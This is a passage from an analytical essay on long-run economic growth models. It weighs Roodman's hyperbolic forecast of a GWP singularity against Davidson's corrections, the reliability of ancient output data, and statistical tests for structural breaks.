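| One figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| **Other series from 10,000 BCE** | | |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| French output per person | 0.95 | 2065 |

The choice between annual and ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves the date by 26 years with data from 10,000 BCE, and by 19 with data from 1 million BCE. Roodman prefers ten-yearly figures because annual ones include booms and recessions. After a boom, output is high and growth is usually slow, which looks like evidence that larger economies grow more slowly and so lowers the estimate of B. This argument is reasonable, but if the model were correct, the spacing of the data would make little difference, as Roodman also says. The large difference suggests that something in the model is wrong, at least over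 short periods. It also means that the 16-year margin understates the uncertainty, since a defensible change to the data moves the median well outside it.

Adding the figures before 10,000 BCE causes a different problem. When fitted to the full million years, with annual data after 1950, the model gives a 98% chance that an economy starting at the size of the first observation never takes off. Of 99 simulated histories, only one avoids decline. Roodman offers two explanations. Humanity may have been very lucky, in which case only the lucky histories contain people who can study them. Or the model may be too simple, partly because it uses the same parameters before and after the evolution of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly to avoid that break. This is sensible, but it implies that at least one regime change has already happened, and it leaves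 open whether there have been others since.

Using data only through 2000, the fit to De Long's series gave a median singularity date of 2022, which has passed without one. The fit to Roodman's series gave a median of 2031, 31 years after the data ended. Adding data to 2019 moved that median to 2047, 28 years after the data ended, so the predicted wait shortened by only three years over 19 years.

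For population, Roodman's method roughly halves Kremer's B and gives a median explosion date of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The fitted B could have been zero or negative, which would have meant no explosion. It is positive, even though the population growth rate has been falling for half a century, because only six of the 37 observations are later than 1960 and the earlier ones show a long acceleration going back to 10,000 BCE.

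The model fits output per person badly. In Roodman's series, output per person rose only from $400 in 10,000 BCE to $658 in 1700, then reached $9,663 by 2019. To produce such a sudden rise, the fitted curve needs a high B, which tends to make simulated histories take off far too early. In the fits for both the world and France, the median history that starts in 10,000 BCE becomes infinite before 6600 BCE. Roodman had warned that the model was less suitable for output per person, because societies reinvest output, not output per person. The failure is still important, because any lasting acceleration of GWP depends on frontier growth, whose history the equation can't reproduce.

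### How economists estimate ancient GWP

Roodman's $5.9 billion figure for GWP in 3000 BCE is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of output per person.

The population estimates before 1500 come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Scholars base such figures on ancient censuses, including those of China and Rome, and on how many people each type of farming could feed. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because, as Roodman explains, authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures.

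The evidence is even thinner before 10,000 BCE. Hanson preferred an estimate from a 1984 paper of half a million people for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. When Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for population density and inhabited area, he got 9.65 million. Kenneth Weiss, who wrote the paper, readily agreed that it probably contained a mistake.

Output per person is harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for later dates. Between these dates, and between year 1 and 10,000 BCE, when output per person is taken to be $400, Roodman assumes that it rose and fell in step with population. Of the 36 GWP figures in the preferred fit, 22 are for 1500 or earlier, and 18 of those depend on this assumption.

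Estimates of past output per person are sometimes wrong about the direction of change. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. In Roodman's series, world output per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell. De Long instead applied the relationship between population growth and income in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to ancient population growth. His method implies that output per person rose from $404 to $494 between 1 and 1000 CE, while Maddison's later figures show a fall from $467 to $453.

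These disagreements about income matter less than they might seem to, because changes in ancient GWP mostly reflect changes in population. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, population in the series rises 42-fold, while output per person rises by only 17%. The early GWP record therefore adds little to the population data that von Foerster and Kremer already had. It shows that population growth sped up but provides almost no separate evidence about output.

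To account for this uncertainty, Roodman's fit gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. Roodman also lowered every figure by an amount that reflects its likely error, then raised every figure in the same way. The oldest figures fell to 37% of their original value in one case and rose to 272% in the other, while recent ones hardly changed. The median explosion year moved only to 2050 and 2043, so the forecast doesn't depend much on whether ancient GWP was higher or lower overall. But both adjustments move all the ancient figures in the same direction, so they don't test for errors in the shape of the record, such as a smooth acceleration where growth was really flat and then jumped.

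Separate regional histories could have tested the equation independently, since the Americas, for example, had almost no contact with Eurasia before 1500. Roodman considered this but found the data inadequate. McEvedy and Jones give figures for the Americas at only seven dates before European contact. The world series is in effect a single history, dominated by Eurasia.

### Starting the data later

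If the oldest figures are doubtful, or belong to a different regime, an obvious response is to leave them out. Davidson reports what then happens to the parameter that describes how each technological advance affects the next. Fitted to data from 10,000 BCE, Roodman's model gives 0.2, which means that research became neither much easier nor much harder over the long run. With data from 1000 CE, the same method gives −1.3, which means that ideas became harder to find. (The estimate from US research data since 1930, mentioned earlier, was about −3.)

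Under Roodman's conversion formula, −1.3 corresponds to a B of about 0.27, half the preferred value. The equation still leads to a singularity, but starting from the 2.9% growth of 2019, it is about 127 years away, in the 2140s, compared with the 63 years calculated earlier for a B of 0.55. Both dates are later than those from the fitted model, which puts growth in 2019 at about 7%.

Davidson finds that models of this type, when fitted to data from 1950 onwards, typically imply instead that growth will slow down and GWP will level off. Those data contain no lasting acceleration for the models to fit.

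A less drastic option is to keep the old data but give them less weight. Davidson tries this in a simpler model, which divides history into periods in which GWP rises by 60% and records how the growth rate changed from each period to the next. It then projects growth by drawing at random from those changes, with more weight on recent ones. If the weight falls by a tenth with each halving of GWP going back in time, an observation from 1820 counts 53% as much as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE counts 23% as much. This discount delays the median date of explosive growth by 10 years. A discount of a fifth delays it by 46 years, and a discount of three-tenths by 190 years. The delay under the steepest discount is also the most sensitive to the choice of periods. It shrinks from 190 years to 34 if GWP doubles in each period instead of rising by 60%.

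Davidson considers discounts of a fifth or more unreasonable, because they let the last 50 years dominate a forecast for a much longer period. That objection is good if the same process has operated throughout, but someone who thinks the process changed around 1880 would want the recent data to dominate. The choice of starting date and weights therefore depends on whether one thinks there has been a regime change, which the forecast was supposed to help determine.

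## Comparing the forecast with growth already observed, and correcting it

One way to check whether the old law still holds is to test the model on data it was not fitted to. Roodman did this by fitting the model only to data from before a given date, then seeing where the next recorded figure fell in its forecast.

### Measuring surprise

To forecast GWP in 1820, Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated 10,000 histories forward from the GWP in 1700. Each history used slightly different parameters, to allow for the imprecision of the fit. In 95% of them, GWP in 1820 was below the recorded $741 billion, so the recorded figure falls at the 95th percentile of the forecast. A percentile near 50 means GWP was about what the model predicted, and one near 0 or 100 means it was surprisingly low or high.

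Repeating this for dates from 1600 to 2019 gives 14 percentiles. If the model is correct, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, since a tenth of outcomes should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, another tenth between its 10th and 20th, and so on. They should also be independent, so that a low percentile at one date does not help predict the next.

This test is harder than comparing recorded GWP with simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. The model does very well on that comparison, with recorded GWP staying mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. But the model's parameters were fitted to the same record, and by modern times the simulations have spread out so far that it is not very hard for GWP to stay near the middle.

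The model does worse on the harder test. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are above the 90th percentile, even though the forecasts for 1870 and 1913 already took account of the fast growth before them. Davidson reports that the figure for 1980 was unsurprising, between the 40th and 50th percentiles, while those for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th. When Roodman fits the model to the whole record instead, the percentiles fall with every observation from 1960 onwards.

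The forecasts were first too low and then too high, as happens when one fits a smooth accelerating curve to a single step up in growth. Growth exceeds the curve during the step, and afterwards the curve keeps steepening while growth does not. Davidson counts the surprise around the industrial revolution as evidence for the step-change view of history. A hyperbolic law that stopped operating around 1900 would also explain the recent low percentiles, but not the high ones of the nineteenth century.

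### How much a run of mild surprises shows

A single observation at the 25th percentile is unremarkable, since a correct model produces one that low a quarter of the time. Four low observations in a row are harder to attribute to chance. If the percentiles are independent, the chance that four given observations all fall below the 30th is 0.3⁴, or about 1 in 120.

That figure depends on how one counts. Four independent percentiles have a 1 in 24 chance of averaging 25 or less. But nobody picked the years 1990 to 2019 in advance, so similar runs in other periods should count too. Among 14 independent percentiles, a run of four in the bottom 30% or the top 30% turns up about one time in eight. A run of three in the top or bottom tenth, like the one in the nineteenth century, turns up only about one time in 50. The nineteenth century is therefore stronger evidence against the model than the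 recent slowdown, though the slowdown gets more attention because it bears directly on the forecast.

Roodman also ran formal tests on the percentiles from the fit to the whole record. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures how far these percentiles depart from an even spread. With annual figures after 1950, the model fails both this test and the check for independence. With one figure per decade, the preferred version, it passes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but Roodman suspects this is only because there are fewer data.

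This suspicion is reasonable. The preferred series has 36 observations, which yield 35 percentiles. If the model is right, ten or eleven of these should be below 30, but at the usual 5% threshold the test would reject the model on that count only if about 19 were. The test also ignores the order of the observations, so it can't distinguish a cluster of high percentiles in one century and a cluster of low ones in another from an ordinary mixture of the two.

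The odds above all multiply separate probabilities, which is valid only if the surprises are independent. In real economies, slow decades tend to follow slow decades. Causes of growth such as birth rates, schooling and the spread of technology change over generations, so whatever held growth down in the 1990s was probably still doing so in the 2000s. If one lasting cause explains all four low figures, they are closer to one surprise at the 25th percentile than to four. Davidson therefore finds the recent data only moderately damaging to the model, and notes that they would be even less surprising if the model allowed for serial correlation.

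The low percentiles thus have at least two explanations, and the percentiles alone are not enough to distinguish them. The law may have changed, or it may still hold but be subject to disturbances that last much longer than the model assumes.

### The size of the shortfall

The slowdown can also be judged against the speed-up the model predicts. GWP has risen 5.4-fold since 1970. With B at 0.55, that should have multiplied the growth rate by 5.4 to the power of 0.55, or about 2.5. Instead, growth averaged 3.5% from 1970 to 2019, down from 4.9% in the two decades before.

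Davidson points to two earlier long slow periods in the world economy: 200 BCE to 1000 CE, when GWP rose only 1.7-fold, and the stall between 1200 and 1400. Acceleration resumed after both. The recent slowdown has lasted fewer years than either, but the economy has grown much more during it without speeding up. The amount of growth seems more relevant than the number of years to a law in which growth depends on size. Davidson gives weight to both measures and concludes that the slowdown is probably not just random, so the earlier recoveries are a poor guide to whether the current slowdown will end.

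The discrepancy is even larger in the leading economies. By Davidson's rough estimate, growth there has been steady for about 120 years, during which output increased 10- to 15-fold. Under the same law, growth would have become three and a half to four and a half times as fast over that period.

Applying the equation to a few countries is not entirely fair, because it describes the whole world and the United States also benefits from research done elsewhere. But some of what the equation leaves out makes steady frontier growth more surprising. Roodman's model assumes that society reinvests a constant share of its output, but leading countries have greatly increased the share they spend on research, and more countries, such as Japan, have joined them.

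A defender of the model could argue that frontier progress comes in spurts and that catch-up growth in poorer countries offsets the slow periods between them, so that only the world total follows a smooth curve. Davidson replies that it would be a surprising coincidence if the two balanced so neatly. If the defence is right, the model's dates are also less reliable, since the next spurt may be a long way off or may never come.

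A percentile test for the frontier uses Roodman's fit to French output per person. According to Davidson, every observation after 1870 is below the median forecast, and most lie between the 20th and 35th percentiles. Eight of those observations date from 1950 or later, and if they were independent, the chance of all eight falling below the median would be 1 in 256. Roodman's fit includes the observations it predicts, which normally makes surprises smaller.

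Even so, the French result deserves little weight. The equation fits this series badly, and the reported percentiles are hard to reconcile with the fitted parameters. With a B of 0.95 and a singularity in 2065, the rate formula gives growth of about 2.3% in 2019 and about 0.8% in 1960, when the economy was much smaller. French output per person was growing by about 4% a year around 1960. Random shocks complicate the comparison but don't come close to explaining that gap, so the observations from the post-war boom should be above the median. The long period of steady growth is better evidence about the frontier than these percentiles.

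### Where the 7% forecast comes from

Roodman's model predicts growth only from the size of the economy. This explains why its median forecast for 2019 was 7.1% growth, which seems odd given that he had fitted the model to data including 2019.

In Roodman's model, two worlds with the same GWP of $73.6 trillion have the same prospects, even if one has been growing at 3% a year for decades and the other at 8%, because the equation does not include last year's growth rate. The fitted curve assigns a typical growth rate to each level of output, and for $73.6 trillion that rate is about 7%. If growth has recently been lower, the model treats the shortfall as the result of random shocks that have ended. It predicts that growth will return to the curve's rate at once, but not that the world will make up the output it has lost.

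The table uses the simple growth equation, with B at 0.55, to work out what the curve implies for earlier years.

| Year | GWP as a share of 2019 | Growth on the fitted curve | Growth recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 19% | 2.8% | 4.9% (average, 1950–1970) |
| 2000 | 50% | 4.8% | 3.7% (average, 2000–2019) |
| 2019 | 100% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

On this curve, 3% growth is normal for an economy of about $15 trillion, a size the world economy passed in the early 1970s. The economy has kept getting larger since then, but its growth rate has not risen with its size.

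Davidson gives two reasons why the model's forecast for the next 20 years is higher than growth in the last 20. First, GWP will be larger, and growth has historically risen with GWP. Second, recent growth was below the curve, and the model assumes an immediate return to it because it treats each period's luck as independent of the last. Only the first reason comes from the theory of accelerating growth. The second pushes the forecast for 2019 up to 7.1%.

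The gap between 7% and 3% is therefore not by itself evidence that growth is about to jump. A forecaster who used this curve in 2000 would already have expected growth of nearly 5%, and would then have seen the gap widen for two decades. A persistent gap may be a reason to doubt that the law still holds, but it does not make growth more likely to catch up.

### Correcting the starting rate by hand

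The simplest correction is to keep the law but start from the world's actual growth rate. With B at 0.55, the rate formula puts the singularity 26 years away if growth is now 7%, and 61 years away if it is 3%.

Growth passes 30% about six years before the singularity in both cases, so explosive growth is about 20 years away in the first case and 55 in the second. The rise from 7% to 30% takes the same time in both. The 35-year difference is the time growth takes to rise from 3% to 7%, which the original forecast leaves out.

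The result depends on which growth rate is taken as current. Using the 2019 rate of 2.9% gives 63 years, while using the 2000 to 2019 average of 3.7% gives 49. A boom or recession may distort a single year's rate, and a long average may miss a recent change. Either way, the correction moves the singularity from the 2040s to between the late 2060s and the early 2080s.

### Davidson's growth multiplier model

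Davidson built a fuller correction that keeps the randomness, the growth multiplier model described in the previous section. It expresses each past change in growth as a multiplier, which is the later period's growth rate divided by the earlier period's. To get the growth rate for each new period, it draws one of these multipliers at random and multiplies the previous period's growth rate by it.

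Davidson illustrates a step with invented data, using periods in which GWP doubles. Growth in the latest period is 1.5% a year, and the past multipliers are 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. If the draw is 2, growth in the next period is 3%, and GWP takes 23 years to double. If the draw is 0.5, growth is 0.75% and the doubling takes 93 years. The next draw multiplies whichever rate resulted, so a low draw also reduces growth in later periods. After a draw of 0.5, a draw of 2 only returns growth to 1.5%.

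In the real data, growth has risen by about 40% on average each time GWP has doubled. If growth starts at 3% and rises by that average at every doubling, it goes through 4.2%, 5.9%, 8.2%, 11.5%, 16.1% and 22.6% before passing 30%. The six doublings at these rates take 17, 12, 9, 6, 5 and 3 years, or 52 in total, so explosive growth begins in the early 2070s. This is close to the 55 years from the hand calculation, as expected, because a 40% rise per doubling corresponds to a B of just under 0.5.

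With random draws, Davidson gets the following dates for the first year of explosive growth.

| Model | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hyperbolic model | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Growth multiplier model, all data weighted equally | 2035 | 2082 | 2870 |
| Growth multiplier model, older data discounted | 2036 | 2093 | no date |

The last entry has no date because that version gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens. It gives a 70% chance of explosive growth by 2200.

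The correction moves the median by 40 to 50 years and the late dates by centuries. The early dates barely change because history includes some large multipliers. For example, average growth was 2.5 times as high in 1870–1913 as in 1820–1870. Three draws of that size in a row would take growth from 3% to 47%, and if GWP rises by 60% in each period, the first two periods would last only about nine years in total. Low draws push the late dates back because slow periods take a long time to pass and every later period starts from a lower growth rate. The original model's range was narrow partly because it ruled out long slow periods, so it makes sense that allowing for them produces a much wider range.

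Changing the amount of growth that defines a period in the model, anywhere from 5% to a tripling of GWP, moves the median date by no more than about ten years, though it can move the latest dates by hundreds. The model also adds each multiplier it draws to the list of past ones, so a run of fast growth makes further fast growth more likely. Davidson finds that removing this feature barely changes the chance of an explosion this century.

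A more important choice is to measure changes in growth as ratios. If growth rises from 0.3% to 3%, repeating the tenfold increase takes it to 30%, while repeating the 2.7 percentage point increase takes it only to 5.7%. Davidson acknowledges that measuring differences would make the model predict explosive growth much later, and justifies ratios by analogy with the hyperbolic model. The multiplier model therefore inherits its tendency to accelerate from the theory it is meant to correct, and changes only the starting point and the role of luck. This means it is not an independent check on whether growth will accelerate.

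### How long slow growth lasts

Davidson thinks the multiplier model overcorrects. It assumes that a slow period permanently lowers all later growth rates in the same proportion, whereas the original model assumes no effect on them. Growth probably returns part of the way to its long-run trend after a slow period. Even so, Davidson considers the multiplier model's probabilities closer to reasonable than the original ones for someone who accepts the basic account of accelerating growth.

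Applying the same correction in 1970 shows how badly full persistence can fail. Growth had averaged 4.9% over the previous two decades, and with B at 0.55, starting from that rate puts the singularity in 2007. The uncorrected curve would have done better because it implied growth of only 2.8% in 1970, which amounts to assuming that the post-war boom was partly luck. Starting from recent growth delays the explosion today only because recent growth has been slow, and the same method brings it forward after a boom.

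Davidson did not build an intermediate model, but the simple equation gives an idea of what one would show. Suppose growth is now 3% when the curve implies 7%. The singularity is then 26 years away if the proportional shortfall disappears at once, about 38 if it halves every 20 years, about 45 if it halves every 50 years, and 61 if it never shrinks.

The historical record gives some evidence about which speed of return is realistic. The high percentiles lasted from 1820 to 1913, and the low ones from 1990 to at least 2019. If these were disturbances around an unchanged law, they lasted for decades or longer, which favours a slow return and dates nearer to the multiplier model's. They may instead be signs that the law is wrong, in which case none of these dates is reliable. All four calculations assume that growth will eventually accelerate as it did in the past.

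Economists who make long-range forecasts often handle serial correlation differently. In what they call low-frequency forecasting, they model growth in output per person as a constant long-run average plus a disturbance that fades slowly. A slow decade therefore makes another slow decade likely, but growth always tends back towards the same average. In the two applications that Davidson reviews, that average is about 2%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations away, so the method implies that it is almost impossible. This would be true even if the data showed clear acceleration, because the model has no parameter for acceleration.

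Roodman's model lets the trend in growth rise but leaves out slow-fading disturbances, while the low-frequency models include them but hold the trend flat. Davidson suggests that a model could combine the two approaches by adding slow-fading disturbances to a trend that is free to rise or fall. Davidson suspects that fitting such a model to data since 1900 would show that growth was very probably not accelerating, with a small chance of a slight acceleration that would eventually become explosive.

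## Testing statistically for a structural break

Econometricians have several tests for whether a law has changed or is merely subject to long disturbances. Each starts from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing changed, and measures how badly the data fit it. The tests differ mainly in how much the user must know about the break beforehand. All are weakest at the end of a series, where a new growth regime would first appear.

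### Four tests

Gregory Chow's 1960 test requires the date of the suspected break. The null hypothesis is that the same parameters apply before and after that date. The user fits the growth equation to the whole series and to each part separately. The separate fits leave smaller errors than the single fit, and the F-statistic shows whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce.

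The date tested for a break has to come from outside the series. Someone who notices that growth has been slow since 1973 and then tests for a break in 1973 has picked the year most favourable to finding one. The test also needs enough data after the date. Suppose annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the average rises from 3% to 4%, the difference takes about nine years to reach two standard errors. Gradual acceleration is harder to detect. If growth starts at 3% and follows the hyperbolic law with a B of 0.55, the upward trend takes about 25 years to reach two standard errors, and by then growth is about 5%.

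When the break date is unknown, one can calculate the statistic at every candidate date and keep the largest. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, and Donald Andrews worked out the theory for a family of such tests in 1993, according to the review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018). The null hypothesis is that no break occurred at any date. The largest of many statistics is often high by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold. For one parameter at the usual 5% level, the threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 when the date is known.

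Andrews's test cannot check for a break in the most recent years, because each candidate date must leave a minimum share of the data on either side. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) calls this rule trimming, and a common choice is 15%. With annual data from 1950 to 2019, that excludes roughly the last ten years. With two centuries of annual data, it excludes the last thirty, so a longer record increases the number of recent years that cannot be tested. In Roodman's preferred series of 36 observations, 15% is five or six observations, which reach back to the 1970s.

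Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes three versions. The first tests no breaks against a fixed number, the second tests no breaks against any number up to a limit (often five), and the third tests a given number of breaks against one more. Each test statistic comes from the break dates that most improve the fit. Every segment must have a minimum length, so the tests can't detect a new regime until it has lasted that long.

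Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu designed a different kind of test to detect bubbles in asset prices. The null hypothesis is a random walk, in which the next change does not depend on the current level. The alternative is an explosive episode, in which, at least for a while, a higher level leads to a larger increase. The user runs the same regression on every sufficiently long stretch of the series and keeps the largest statistic. The test does not trim the end of the series, so analysts can use it to watch for bubbles as they form, but an episode has to continue for some time before the statistic passes the threshold.

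If applied directly to output, this test would classify steady 3% growth as explosive, because each year's output is 1.03 times the last. Taking logarithms solves that problem, because steady growth then adds the same amount each year. But an explosive path in the logarithm of output is Lee's double-exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, so a positive result would be evidence of acceleration but not of a singularity.

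Serial correlation can also produce a false break in all four tests, because a long run of slow decades looks like a lower average. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* explains how to adjust the Wald statistic, which is closely related to F, for correlated errors. It also warns that the standard thresholds may be inaccurate in small samples and suggests simulating new ones from the data (bootstrapping). The GWP series is a small sample, with only a few dozen figures for twelve thousand years.

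### How a smooth curve produces a break

Whether a test finds a structural break depends on how it assumes growth behaves without one. Most applied tests assume a constant percentage growth rate within each segment. Suppose instead that output follows a hyperbolic curve exactly, with B at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047. Growth then averages 0.94% a year from 1800 to 1900 and 2.07% from 1900 to 2000. A test that assumes constant rates will find a break, even though no parameter of the curve has changed.

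The test can strongly support a false break. Over the full two centuries, the best single break falls around 1951, with average growth of 1.1% before it and 2.7% after. If annual growth varies around the curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the Wald statistic at that date is nearly 40, above the threshold of 8.7.

Changing the sample can reveal when a test has mistaken smooth acceleration for a break. On the same smooth curve, data from 1700 to 1900 put the best break around 1830, which a historian might easily attribute to the industrial revolution. The date of a real break should stay roughly the same when the sample changes. Allowing several breaks can also reveal the mistake, because a smooth acceleration then appears as a series of periods, each with faster growth than the last.

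When the null hypothesis is hyperbolic growth, steady exponential growth counts as a structural break. As derived earlier, y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year under the hyperbolic law. If growth instead stays at 3% a year and B is 0.55, y^(−B) halves every 42 years, and so does its annual fall. A test for a constant annual fall would therefore find a break in an economy that had grown steadily since 1900.

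*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) takes this view of Maddison's data, with B fixed at 1, so the hyperbolic law makes the reciprocal of output a straight line. Nielsen finds that a line fits the reciprocal of world output from 1000 to 1955, with a singularity in 1972, and that growth fell below the hyperbolic path from about 1955. There is no sign of a take-off at the industrial revolution. In Western Europe, the line fits from 1500 to 1900, and growth falls below the hyperbolic path in the following decade.

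Nielsen judges the fit largely by eye, which makes large errors in growth rates easy to miss. The fitted line implies world growth of 1.3% a year from 1870 to 1913 and 2.7% from 1913 to 1950, compared with 2.1% and 1.8% in Roodman's series. Some of Nielsen's regional results also show accelerations. Growth in Africa moved to a much steeper hyperbolic path around 1820, and growth in Asia rose above its path around 1950.

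The date of the slowdown depends heavily on B. Growth must fall below Nielsen's curve before 1972, when the curve becomes infinite. On the curve with B at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, growth doesn't pass 3.5%, the recorded average for 1970 to 2019, until around 1995. Two hyperbolic null hypotheses can therefore give dates for the same slowdown that are forty years apart.

Slower-than-exponential growth is also a plausible null hypothesis. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantities of inputs such as labour and capital, rises by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. It also finds upward breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when that amount increased. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again finds that the data favour additive over exponential growth, and that professional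 forecasts match the additive model. If these papers are right, productivity growth will slow in percentage terms unless another upward break occurs.

### Results for individual countries

The best-known evidence for steady growth comes from Charles Jones's *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). Jones fitted a constant growth rate to US output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The projection was only about 5% above actual output. Growth averaged 1.81% a year up to 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

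Jones also tested for a single shift in average growth at an unknown date. The largest Wald statistic was 2.14, well below the 6.17 needed for significance even at the lenient 15% level Jones used. But trimming limited the candidate dates to 1896 through 1970, which excluded the productivity slowdown that economists usually date to 1973.

Failing to find a break is weak evidence that there was none. Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987 and estimated that growth had risen by 0.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88, so growth could have doubled without the test detecting it. The interval for a steady trend was narrower, from −0.25 to +0.28 percentage points per decade.

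Jones's interval is narrow enough to count against hyperbolic growth at the frontier. If US output per person had followed the equation with B at 0.55, starting from its average growth before 1929, growth would have been nearly 10% by 1987. The average trend would have been about 0.55 percentage points per decade, twice the top of the interval. The American record can therefore rule out a strong acceleration more easily than it can establish a constant rate, though this does not refute an equation for world output.

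Other rich countries have less steady records. Of the 14 that Jones examined, Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom grew significantly faster after the Second World War than they had before 1930. In Japan the increase was 4 percentage points. All except Australia had suffered badly in the war, and growth in several of them declined as they recovered. Jones suggests that new capital was unusually productive because the war had destroyed so much of the old capital. If so, these structural breaks did not involve a lasting change in the mechanism of growth.

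A war or depression can also lower output permanently without changing the growth rate. In *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, Papell and Prodan (2014) therefore distinguish between an unbroken trend, a trend with shifts in level, and a trend with shifts in growth. Using more than 139 years of data, they find evidence against constant steady-state growth. The steady growth of the United States may thus be a poor guide to advanced economies in general.

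*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) is the most detailed study of the start of modern growth. It uses wages and population to estimate productivity in England from 1250. As in Kremer's model, more workers on the same land mean lower wages unless productivity rises. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. Productivity had apparently not grown in more than three centuries. After that, population and wages began to rise together.

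The three economists allow one break at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800 and assume another in 1810. In their simple model, the most likely date for the earlier break is 1600. They put a 60% probability on a date before 1640 and 73% on one before 1680, which makes it unlikely that growth began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The fuller model adds capital and lets land become less important as coal replaces muscle and firewood. The most likely date is still 1600, but the changes in growth are much smaller.

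| Period | Productivity growth per decade, simple model | Productivity growth per decade, full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 to about 1600 | 0% | 0% |
| About 1600 to 1810 | 4% | 2% |
| 1810 to 1860 | 19% | 5% |

Much of the apparent break in 1810 thus comes from what the simple model leaves out. The earlier break, in 1600, is harder to explain away, but the study compares only constant rates before and after it. In the simple model, the 95% range for growth before 1600 runs from −1% to 2% per decade, which includes the 0.4% that Bouscasse and colleagues derive from Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500. Between 1600 and 1810, the estimated rate rises from 3.2% to 4.2% and then 4.5% per decade. These results fit either a break in 1600 or a slow acceleration that became visible around then.

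### Smooth acceleration or a few large steps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) presents the most developed alternative to a smooth curve. Its May 2000 revision fits 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE with three phases of exponential growth. The formula allows each transition between phases to be sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Date it becomes dominant |
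|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The change to farming is sharp in this fit, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry is very gradual, so industry becomes dominant only in 2020. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters to the curve's three, so it should fit more closely. The hunting phase also depends on the 1984 population estimate described earlier, which probably contained a mistake.

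Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming it will differ from the present one about as much as each past mode differed from the one before. Growth sped up more than a hundredfold each time, which gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. These estimates are close together, but they rest on only three comparisons, one of which treats the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode. The timing is much less certain. If each mode lasts until output has grown by a similar factor, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

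Hanson also refitted the preferred model using only data up to 1900. It then predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials together, predicted 35-fold growth. For recent growth, the preferred model's prediction is too high, like that of Roodman's equation. Its growth rate at the midpoint of the transition is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% in 2020, well above the actual 3%.

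Roodman objects that Hanson's formula makes output depend on time rather than on the state of the economy. Taken literally, it implies that industrial growth was already under way among our ancestors two million years ago but was too small to notice. Hanson offers a more plausible interpretation, in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Growth would then depend on scale, as in the hyperbolic model, but would accelerate in jumps. Roodman adds that a continuing series of ever faster modes would also end in a singularity.

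Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data do not show a hyperbolic trend. Every theory has to account for the rise in growth around the industrial revolution, so the test is whether growth was already rising before it. Garfinkel regressed population growth on population size, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later figures one by one. The estimated B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750.

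This result depends on how one weights the data. Giving longer intervals more weight makes B significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of a single observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, B is not significant until roughly the industrial revolution. A positive B for the whole record also proves little. Garfinkel shows that a population that does not grow at all before 1700 and grows at exactly 2% afterwards also gives a B significantly above zero, so a real break can be mistaken for continuous acceleration.

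Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, whereas any value above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. It excludes Kremer's value of 1, includes zero, which corresponds to exponential growth, and ends just short of Roodman's 0.55. The ancient record is therefore too imprecise to distinguish exponential from moderately hyperbolic growth. The figures are also unreliable. Garfinkel traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph.

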